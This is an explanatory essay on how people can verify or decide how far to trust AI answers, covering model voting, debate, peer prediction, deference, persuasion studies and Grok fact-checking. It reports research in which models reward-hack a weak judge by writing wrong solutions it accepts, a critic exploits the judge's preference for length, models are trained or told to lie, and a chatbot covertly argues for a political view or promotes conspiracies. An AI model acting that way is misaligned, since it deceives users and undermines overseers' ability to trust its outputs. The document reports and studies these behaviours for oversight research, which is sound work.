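In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by AI. About 45% included some code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI later withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code, as one would expect if the checking works, but three cases are too few to show much.

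The code that came with the other papers didn't always support their main claims. According to Xena, for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never said the code covered everything, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" beside a paper still has to find out which statement Lean checked.

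Checking that a formal statement correctly expresses a theorem can take a Lean expert seconds or a very long time. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib. Axiom, a company, has a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and the Xena post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

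Lean can do little for most everyday questions. In the dispute over the late house extension, a program could check the arithmetic but not how much of the delay was the builder's fault.

### Asking several models

When there is no verifier, a user can ask several models and go with the majority. The case for this goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published it in 1785. Suppose each judge answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent. A majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

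*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 80%, this is 51.2% + 38.4% = 89.6%. For five judges the formula is

*p*⁵ + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + 10*p*³(1 − *p*)²

which gives 94.2%. If the judges always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time however many there are. And if each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three independent judges does worse than one, at 35%.

How much a user should trust agreement between judges also depends on whether their errors are independent. When three independent judges with 80% accuracy all agree, they are right 98.5% of the time. If their errors are fully correlated, they always agree but are right only 80% of the time, and a user who sees three matching answers can't tell from the answers alone which case applies.

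Language models learn from much of the same text, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether voting works anyway. They used five open-weight models with 4 to 235 billion parameters and four sets of yes-or-no questions, covering general facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events. Each model answered each question 25 times, so pooling the models gave 125 votes per question.

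They tried five voting rules. The first four were a simple majority, the most confident answer, votes weighted by confidence, and votes weighted by how popular each model expected its answer to be. The fifth picks the answer that is more popular than the voters predicted, so it can find the right answer even when only a minority know it. Suppose 80% of people say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but on average people predict that 92% will. "No" then gets 20% of the votes when people expected 8%, so the rule picks "no", which is right because the capital is Harrisburg.

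None of the five rules consistently beat asking a model once. On general facts, a majority vote raised one model from 74% to 80%, but it left a larger model at 80% and the smallest at 61%. On future events, every rule did about as well as a coin toss. On the expert questions, each model was right only 10% to 28% of the time, so the majority was usually wrong. There were only 35 expert questions. They came from an exam whose compilers had rejected questions that leading models could answer, so the results overstate how often models share a mistake.

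Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found better evidence of correlated errors in mathematics, where there are many possible wrong answers. When several models got a problem wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. The researchers also showed models 10,000 strings of random characters and told them to pick A, B, C or D. Although no answer was correct, some pairs of models agreed much more often than by chance, with a correlation of up to 0.35. The cause might be trivial, such as a habit of picking a letter that appears in the string, so this is weaker evidence about factual mistakes than the mathematics result.

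The experiment used only open-weight models, binary questions and prompts that asked for a short answer without a search, so it doesn't rule out gains from voting among the strongest current models or on questions that reward longer reasoning. But a user can't tell from the votes alone whether a particular agreement comes from shared knowledge or a shared mistake. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning* reaches the same conclusion and recommends looking up evidence or asking a person.

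A second model is more useful for finding mistakes than for ruling them out. If two models contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, and the user knows to look further. If they agree, their agreement is stronger evidence when they relied on different sources. On a question about past rainfall, for example, a model that has read the rainfall records adds more than another model answering from memory.

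### Having two models argue

In the method called debate, two models defend opposite answers in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model and who picks a winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

"AI Safety via Debate" argues that when two models debate in front of a judge, lying should be harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to defend every part of a false story, while an opponent only needs to expose one bad step. If one model claims that 8,633 is prime, the other can reply that it equals 89 times 97, which the judge can check by multiplying. The case for debate is weaker when the judge can't check the decisive step, or when a false argument is so long and complicated that even the honest model can't find the flaw.

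*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early debate experiments. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates didn't help judges answer questions about a text. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) got better results when the debaters could read the text and the judge couldn't. But Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when the debaters had no such extra information, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Much of the earlier benefit may therefore have come from debaters quoting passages that the judge hadn't seen.

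Carro and colleagues tested debate with human judges and no hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated questions about little-known developments in science and technology, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the subject. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer and the judge could question it, there was no real change in accuracy (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

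The gain is encouraging but small. The percentages correspond to about 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. The final accuracy of 57.6% isn't far above a coin toss. Judges who were at least 75% confident after the debate did better, with 74% accuracy. Combining the judges' votes also helped, but having them talk it over first added no further improvement.

The results were less consistent when other models were the judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while the small Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance. These models mostly knew the answers already, so they had less room to improve than the human judges and more room to get worse. In panels made up of copies of one model, a judge with the right answer was more likely to switch to a majority's wrong answer than a judge with the wrong answer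 was to switch to a majority's right one. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives a plausible account of when debate works, though it tested only five combinations of models, too few to establish a rule. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged. Debate helped in three combinations, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the criticism for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to report the critic's objections without testing them.

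Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds made no measurable difference. A user with an answer from one model could therefore ask another for its most specific objection and then check that objection. If the objection is that a program fails when a list is empty, the user can run the program on an empty list.

### Debate during training

A model trained on a weak judge's rewards can learn to fool the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using rewards from a weaker judge. Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell, because it was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge would accept.

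Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when a program checked the answers against a key. The critic raised the peak only slightly, but it also kept accuracy high afterwards, which matters more because a developer working on questions without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

But the critic could also fool the judge. In early runs its criticisms grew longer, and it soon won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with limits of up to 150 words, which also stopped the critic from fully explaining complicated mistakes. They think training with debate will usually produce a critic that exploits the judge unless developers add such restrictions.

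### Having two models work it out together

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, replaced the contest with a joint search for the truth. Two advisers look for the crux of their disagreement, and either may switch sides. After up to five turns, a weaker model reads the discussion and gives an answer. Jiang and colleagues tested this on 620 expert-level questions on which exactly one adviser was initially right.

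| How the final answer was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after reading two separate arguments | 57.0% |
| Judge after a collaborative discussion | 62.1% |
| Always following the stronger adviser | 64.6% |

Collaboration clearly beat debate, but debate did slightly worse than chance. Exactly one adviser was right at the start, so tossing a coin between their answers would have scored 50%. Always following the stronger adviser would have beaten both methods overall, though a user would need to know which adviser that was. Collaboration scored 67.6% with one pair of advisers, against 64.9% for the stronger adviser, but only 56.5% with the other pair, against 64.4%.

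The judge added very little. The advisers reached agreement at least 96% of the time, and the judge then almost always accepted their shared answer, even when one adviser had given up a correct answer to agree. Jiang and colleagues call this an "agreement trap". They also assume that both advisers are honest. Collaboration can therefore help two honest models pool what they know, but it gives little protection against a model trying to mislead.

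### Scoring answers by what they predict

*Peer prediction* is designed to reward honesty even when the judge is too weak to know the answer. Suppose two models say when a bridge opened. A third, much smaller model tries to predict the second model's answer, first without any help and then after reading the first model's answer. The first model's score is the improvement:

score = log P(second answer, given the first) − log P(second answer)

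Suppose the small model gives "1931" a 5% chance of being the second model's answer. If the first model also answers 1931, that chance might rise to 40%, for a score of log 8, or about 2.1. If the first model lies and answers 1948, the chance might fall to 2%, for a score of about −0.9. The small model only has to estimate how one answer changes the chance of another, which doesn't require the date the bridge opened.

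The method rests on a result from game theory. If all the models share the same assumptions about how their answers are related, none can expect to gain by lying while the others are honest. Other ways of answering may also be stable in this sense, but none has a higher expected score than honesty. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) proved in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* that something close to this holds even when the models' assumptions differ, provided there are enough models and they are varied.

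The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They retrained it using peer-prediction scores from a 0.135-billion-parameter model. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model rate the answers directly.

In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues instructed some copies of a model to lie and others to be honest, then checked how well the scores distinguished the two groups. Direct ratings were worse than guessing when the liars were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap grew, and it still worked when the liars were more than 100 times larger than the judge.

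The deceptive models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters, so they were much less capable than today's leading models, and they lied because they were instructed to. The main theorems cover a model that lies without coordinating with others, and how to prevent collusion is still largely an open problem. Correlated errors are a problem even without collusion. If every model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, each model's answer helps to predict the others', and the score does not penalise the mistake. Peer prediction therefore tests honesty more than truth, and it is more useful to developers than to someone with a single question.

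### Whether explanations help people spot errors

Most users just read the model's explanation and see whether it makes sense. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works by asking 19 undergraduates to judge whether a model's answers to competition mathematics problems were right. Each student judged eight answers without an explanation and eight with one. The students were right 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them.

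That amounts to four judgements out of 152, so it doesn't show that explanations do harm. But there is no sign that the explanations helped these students, who had passed a mathematics test to take part and could often work out the answers themselves. Explanations did help AI judges that had to respond immediately, raising their accuracy from 55% to 85%. People who can't solve a problem might benefit in the same way, but the study didn't include any.

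Zhu and colleagues had AI judges assess seven models on five sets of questions to measure whether the models' explanations made their errors easier to catch. The most accurate models tended to do worst, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to spot. Training on human preferences seems to contribute. The researchers looked at wrong answers to school arithmetic problems that a judge had accepted when it saw only the answer. With one model's explanations, judges caught 72% of these errors before the training and 60% after it. The training probably made explanations of wrong answers more fluent, and so more convincing.

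New information helped the judges. For mathematics, the researchers compared each explanation with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out where they differed. That wasn't enough for factual questions, but judges caught more errors when a stronger model had checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones. Rewriting the explanations in simpler language or numbered steps didn't reliably help. Making the model sound less certain when its confidence was low didn't reliably help either, because its confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right.

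A user can get new information by asking which document supports each step and then opening it. Checking the answer against the document will reveal a wrong date or figure even if the explanation reads well.

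## Deciding how far to rely on a model that knows more than you

Checking the source behind every answer would take more time than most answers are worth, and some answers cite no source. Someone who asks a model about a rash or a strange noise in the boiler often has to decide how much to trust the reply without checking it. *Deference* means adopting another's answer because of who gave it, instead of using one's own judgement. Philosophers were debating when deference is rational long before chatbots existed, mostly with doctors and pastors in mind.

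### Replacing your own reasons or adding to them

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's word should replace a person's own reasons for believing something, a view known as *preemption*. Baril explains in a review of her 2012 book, *Epistemic Authority*, that on this view a person should treat a source as an authority if they conscientiously judge that a belief taken from it will survive their own later reflection better than one they work out for themselves. Zagzebski counts some nonhuman sources as authorities, including thermometers and GPS systems.

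A person who accepts an authority doesn't forget their old reasons. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, recounts Zagzebski's comparison with a driver at a red light. The driver may be in a hurry and fear a fine, but stops because the law requires it, without weighing the hurry against the fine. Similarly, a patient who accepts a doctor's authority still remembers what they read about their rash, but leaves it out of the decision.

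The main argument for this view comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose an adviser makes fewer mistakes than you do, and you give the adviser's opinion some extra weight when it differs from the one you have already formed. Your error rate falls to the adviser's in the cases where you end up agreeing, but stays as high as before in the cases where you keep your own opinion. You would therefore do best to follow the adviser every time.

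Zagzebski supports this with experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise, and the subject has to predict the next flash. Rats always choose green, so they are right 75% of the time. People choose green about 75% of the time, so if their choices are unrelated to the flashes, they are right only about 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

Lackey rejects preemption, partly because it makes absurd advice hard to recognise. If a doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour, the patient can recognise the absurdity only by comparing the advice with what they already know about pills, which is the kind of weighing Zagzebski rules out. Zagzebski replies that such advice can show that the doctor is no longer an authority, but the patient still has to weigh the advice to find that out.

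Lackey also points out that Raz's argument doesn't require anyone to set their own reasons aside. A person could weigh everything, find that the expert's word always outweighs the rest, and get the same score as the rats. They could do even better by following the expert except when certain that the expert is wrong. This works only if their certainty is reliable, and people are often certain of things that are false. Lackey would treat experts as advisers who should be able to explain their advice and answer questions, and would weigh that advice with the other evidence.

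Some positions fall in between. In *Epistemic Authority*, a survey of the debate, Jäger (2022) allows that someone who knows nothing about a subject may be right to replace their own reasons with the judgment of a source known to be highly reliable. A small advantage in reliability isn't enough. If one person is right 80% of the time and another 78%, the first isn't normally an authority for the second.

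Jäger also tells a story about the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated that he should fly a certain route at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to take another route at 5,500 feet, and flew off without explaining. Bocheński followed, but he could not tell whether the instructor had considered his reasons. A chatbot's user is better placed because they can state their reasons and ask again, but if the model then changes its answer, the change may only be sycophancy.

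### Whether a model can be an authority

Philosophers disagree about whether AI can be an authority. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) argues that a system that is reliable and better placed than its user could be one, even if it has no beliefs. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) describes a similar view from Rico Hauswald, who thinks AI can be an authority in a functional sense because people relate to it much as they do to human experts. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that even a highly accurate system has genuine expertise, and *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* argues that language models are not authorities at all.

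This disagreement matters less to someone deciding whether to believe a particular answer. People sensibly trust a thermometer about the temperature even though it has no expertise, but they need to know how often it is right and whether they would notice if it broke.

The difficult part with AI is noticing when it fails. Lange says that human experts often reveal their failures by hesitating, contradicting themselves or ignoring professional standards, whereas AI systems give no such clear signs. Current chatbots can express doubt, so this claim is too strong, but their stated confidence can be a poor guide to which answers are wrong.

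Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, its user is right 70% of the time, and the user can't tell the model's mistakes from its correct answers. Zagzebski's view implies that the user should follow the model every time and accept ten mistakes in a hundred. On Lackey's view, the user should weigh the model's answer against other evidence, but a user with no other evidence has nothing to weigh it against. The two views therefore lead to the same choice on most questions, but they differ when the user knows something about the case that the model may have missed.

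Lange tries to say when that difference should count. By default, the user should defer strongly to a system with a proven advantage. The user should hold back if people haven't tested the system in the relevant area, if there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable source disagrees, or if the user has information that the system probably didn't consider. Lange thinks few current systems deserve such deference even by default. Medical imaging programs come close when they have passed rigorous clinical trials and doctors can question odd results.

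All of this assumes that somebody can measure how often the system is right. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term *cognitive islands* for subjects in which only an expert can judge another expert and no outside test exists. Anyone can check a model's dates against an encyclopaedia, but a reader who knows no Hungarian can't judge whether the model has caught the tone of a Hungarian poem. On such a subject, the user can't know that the model is right 90% of the time, and so can't apply Raz's argument.

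### When overruling the model helps

The example of the 90% model and the 70% user can show how much accuracy a user loses by deferring too little. Suppose they both answer 100 equally important yes-or-no questions. The user chooses an answer before seeing the model's, then overrules the model on 20 questions and accepts its answer on the other 80.

Let *w* be the number of overruled questions on which the model was wrong. Overruling it on those gains *w* right answers, and overruling it on the rest loses 20 − *w*. The total is therefore

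right answers = 90 + *w* − (20 − *w*) = 70 + 2*w*

To get back to 90, the user needs *w* to be 10. The model made only ten mistakes, so the user would have to catch every one. Someone who overrules this model in a fifth of cases therefore can't do better than someone who always follows it.

They will usually do much worse. If the user's mistakes are independent of the model's, the two disagree on 34 questions. The model is right on 27 of these and the user on 7. A user who overrules the model on 20 of the 34 at random will catch about four of its mistakes and finish with about 78 right answers, which is more than the 70 they would get alone but 12 fewer than they would get by deferring. People can easily mistake this habit for careful independent thinking.

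Overruling the model helps on topics where the user is unusually well informed and the model is unusually weak. Suppose ten of the 100 questions are about the user's own street, where the user is right 95% of the time and the model 60%. The model is right on about 93% of the other questions, so its average is still 90%. If the user trusts their own answers about the street and follows the model on everything else, they can expect 9.5 + 84 = 93.5 right answers. They overrule the model only about four times, because they agree with it on the other street questions.

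More generally, if the user and the model make mistakes independently, the user should overrule the model on a yes-or-no question only when the user is more reliable on questions of that kind. A user who is no more reliable than usual should follow the model, even after weighing everything as Lackey recommends. Overruling is even riskier when there are more than two possible answers, because the user and the model can give different wrong answers.

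The user can also treat a disagreement as a reason to check. The 34 disagreements include seven of the model's ten mistakes. If the user can look up those 34 answers in a reliable source, they will finish with 97 right answers. The other three mistakes go unnoticed because the user made them too. This method works only if the user answers each question before reading the model's answer, which takes some effort and is easy to skip.

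### Systems that only answer questions

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers an *oracle*, a highly capable AI that only answers questions. He warns that an oracle could give its operator great power and would offer little protection against foolish use. This risk remains even though an oracle seems safer than an AI that acts by itself, because people decide what to do with its answers. People could get useful work even from an oracle they didn't trust by asking questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. The danger grows when they accept its answers without checking, and in practice people can come to treat any chatbot this way.

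When everyone asks the same system, they share its errors. Suppose 1,000 people each put the same question to a different adviser, and each adviser has an independent 90% chance of being right. About 900 people get the right answer, and the other 100 will probably soon meet someone who disagrees with them. If all 1,000 ask one model with the same accuracy and get the same reply, they are all right on about nine questions in ten and all wrong on the rest. Average accuracy is the same in both cases, but the single model removes the disagreement that might have exposed its mistakes. Asking a second model helps less than it seems to if the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

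Goldhaber's hope in trusted advisers depends on this uniformity, because people could act together more easily if they knew everyone else was hearing much the same advice. But they could unite just as quickly behind advice that was wrong.

An oracle's predictions can also change what they predict. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing this year if its customers stay calm. If a widely trusted model predicts that the bank will probably fail, customers withdraw their money and it does fail. A forecast that the bank would survive would probably have come true too, so the model's accuracy score wouldn't show that its forecast ruined a sound bank. A more capable model could account for its own influence, but both forecasts would still be accurate, so accuracy alone wouldn't favor the harmless one. Other predictions make themselves false. If a model tells every driver that the bridge is the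 quickest way into town, the extra traffic will soon make it slower than other routes.

### Losing the ability to check

People who stop working out answers for themselves may get worse at it. In the earlier example, a user who was right 70% of the time could find seven of the model's ten mistakes by checking 34 disagreements. If that user's accuracy fell to 50%, no better than chance, they would have to check 50 disagreements to find only five of the mistakes.

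Lange expects experts to stay in practice if they keep weighing a system's output against their own reasoning, but offers no measurements. Some evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the tool, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, so differences between the patients or heavier workloads may explain part of the fall. The tool also wasn't a chatbot. The result is still worrying because these doctors had years of practice before the tool arrived.

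There is also evidence that people defer too readily. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* cites a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than those who engaged with the reasoning. It also cites interviews and surveys from India in which users often treated AI judgements as correct whatever the stakes. Neither finding shows that people should defer less to every system, because the effect of deferring depends on how good the advice is. A person who is right 70% of the time gains a lot by following a model that is right 90% of the time.

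People may also argue less with a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to another person and others to an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people, and many said that it couldn't hold a real opinion or that its position was fixed. People who thought they were talking to an AI apparently saw little point in arguing, and so didn't rehearse objections that might have protected their views.

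### Influence over what people believe

Whoever trains a widely used model can affect what its users believe, and Goldhaber notes that AI companies have an incentive to make their models play down the dangers of AI. Their influence depends partly on how persuasive a model can be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with human persuaders. People rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with a model or a person.

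Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did. AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Later, 43 of the debaters spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. Their results improved slightly, though this could have been due to chance, and AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

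The gap vanished when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed. Its advantage therefore seems to come from the amount of information it can provide. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits and about 12 with them. The number of claims predicted how persuasive each group was better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were also very poor at spotting falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

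This is a problem for Lackey's view of experts as advisers. Lackey suggests that people who can't tell which expert is more reliable can at least tell which one explains things clearly and listens well. But those qualities may no longer be good evidence of who is right. In a further experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues had AI and professional fundraisers ask people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity. People rated the AI's arguments as stronger and found it more empathetic. It raised donations by about 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for the fundraisers.

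When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

In earlier experiments by the same group, with nearly 77,000 participants, the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. But a persuasive model isn't necessarily inaccurate. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

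A developer's choices can make a large difference to how far a model can be relied on. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue either for it or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants reported more trust in AI after it had argued for the conspiracy. But an instruction to use only accurate information made the models much worse at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. Later corrections also reversed the damage.

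Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. That distinction offers less protection when a model makes 37 claims in 15 minutes, because few people will inspect each one, even if they could in principle.

All these experiments put people into a conversation designed to change their minds. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion by a chatbot during ordinary use. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 people use it for four weeks before the test began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.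 Another group used an unmodified chatbot for those eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, and the true effect could have been zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. One reason the covert effect was so small is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and never to 40% of the people it was meant to influence, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings.

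Even the people in the covert group who saw the arguments changed their views much less than those in the open conversation, so the rarity of the arguments can't fully explain the difference. A passing remark is probably less persuasive than a sustained argument. The covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried harder to persuade users covertly might lose customers.

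These results are consistent with Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), which finds no evidence that AI's success in persuasion studies has carried over to the real world. But Velez and colleagues tested only one policy and changed only the chatbot's instructions. A developer could also train a model to be more persuasive, or could slant its answers on many subjects at once. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could detect such a change by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and comparing its answers, since any covert influence has to appear in what it writes.

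The experiment is also less reassuring for people who ask a model who is right. The covert chatbot had to wait for an opening, and in most conversations none came. Someone who asks a model to settle a political argument has already raised the subject and wants a full answer, so their exchange is much closer to the conversation that moved opinion by 21 points. An ordinary answer should have less effect than one from a model instructed to persuade, but the user can't see what instructions the model has.

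## Using AI to settle disputes about public facts

When someone on X asks Grok whether a post is true, the answer appears under the post, where everyone in the argument can see it. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, cite a count of about 1.56 million such requests in English to Grok and Perplexity, a rival chatbot, between February and September 2025. Nobody on X has to accept the answer, but in prediction markets, where people bet on public events, somebody has to decide what happened before anyone gets paid.

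### What people ask Grok

Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, sampled 169,137 exchanges with Grok from the spring of 2025. In about 18% of the requests, users asked Grok to verify something, and in 37% they asked for other information. Politics was the most common subject. Grok's replies were public but rarely reached anyone except the person who asked.

Wack and Warren studied requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Grok usually replied in about a minute. Of the 24,439 posts it was asked about and answered, it called 40% true and 38% false, gave a mixed verdict on 20%, and declined to rule on the rest. The split between true and false varied little by topic. Excluding mixed verdicts, Grok called 49% of posts about religion and identity true, and 58% of those about science and climate.

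If those verdicts are roughly right, people doubt true posts about as often as false ones. Many tests of chatbots don't reflect this because they contain only falsehoods. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims in the news more than 28% of the time. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) got better results with 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. A chatbot that called everything false could get a perfect score on both tests and still misjudge about half the posts that X users ask about.

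Grok also gives people little to check. Only 30% of its answers in Wack and Warren's sample named a source or included a link. Another 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest just gave a verdict.

### How often the checkers agree

In the largest study of these requests, Renault and colleagues hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts. According to Wack and Warren, Grok's verdict matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers matched one another 59.3% of the time. Because the fact-checkers disagreed with one another about 40% of the time, their verdicts are a poor standard for judging Grok's accuracy.

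An earlier version of the study, *@Grok Is This True?*, used 100 posts and had less favourable results for Grok. The bot agreed with fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, significantly less often than the fact-checkers agreed with one another (64.0%). Versions of Grok that developers can use directly did better than the bot on X, so a good result for a model doesn't necessarily apply to the chatbot the public uses.

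In the same version, Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts they both rated, and opposite ratings, one true and the other false, to 13.6%. Wack and Warren found more agreement when they looked only at posts that Grok had rated simply true or false. When Perplexity's model could reach a verdict on these posts, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to involve posts that are partly true.

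Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, found the same pattern in five leading models, including Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.5. The models could search the web, and they rated 1,000 claims that users had submitted to Lenz, a fact-checking company, as "true", "mostly true", "mixed", "mostly false" or "false". At least one model differed from the others on 63% of the 997 claims with usable answers.

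That figure makes the models look less consistent than they are. On 40% of the claims, the two most distant verdicts were only one label apart, such as "true" and "mostly true". They were two or more labels apart on 23%, and ranged from "true" to "false" on just 3%. The models also used the labels differently. Gemini rated 60% of claims "true" and Perplexity's model only 32%, but the combined shares for "true" and "mostly true" were 67% and 60%.

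Lenz's chief executive led the study, and the company has an interest in showing that asking one chatbot isn't enough. The study measured disagreement without establishing which verdicts were right. Each model judged each claim only once, so some of the differences may be no more than the variation in one model's answers when it is asked twice. Still, a 23% rate of larger disagreements is high enough to matter. The rate was 30% for health claims and 13% for history.

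The models' confidence partly predicted how much they would disagree. Their verdicts were two or more labels apart on only 3% of claims when all five rated their confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10, but on 54% when at least one rated its confidence at 6 or below.

### Where the answers come from

Chatbots often get questions about public facts right by finding an answer that a person has already worked out. The British charity Full Fact asked several chatbots about false stories, published articles debunking the stories, and asked again. Grok and one Gemini model then used Full Fact's work to correctly identify some images of Earth as AI-generated. Two other Gemini models still gave wrong information.

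Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checker PolitiFact had already rated. Web search helped only moderately, even though the ratings were online. Giving the models PolitiFact's summaries helped much more. Such summaries are useful for old claims that recur, but they don't yet exist for new claims.

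Breaking news is especially difficult for chatbots. They can report what trustworthy sources have found, but in the first hours of a war those sources may not have found anything. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes users turning to Grok while X filled with AI-generated footage of fake strikes and recycled pictures of other wars.

### Who asks and who owns the answer

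*@Grok Is This True?* found that people who asked Grok for fact-checks were more likely to be Republicans, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. Both groups more often questioned posts by Republicans, and both chatbots more often rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary raters have reached similar results. This agreement doesn't establish whether Republican-leaning accounts' posts are less accurate or all these checkers lean the same way.

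The study also showed chatbot fact-checks to 1,592 Americans. The checks improved the accuracy of their beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do. But Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew a check came from Grok, though not when they knew it came from Perplexity. Experiments from 2020 and 2022 also found a political divide. In University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026), AI fact-checkers reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. A correct verdict can fail to settle a dispute because one side distrusts its source.

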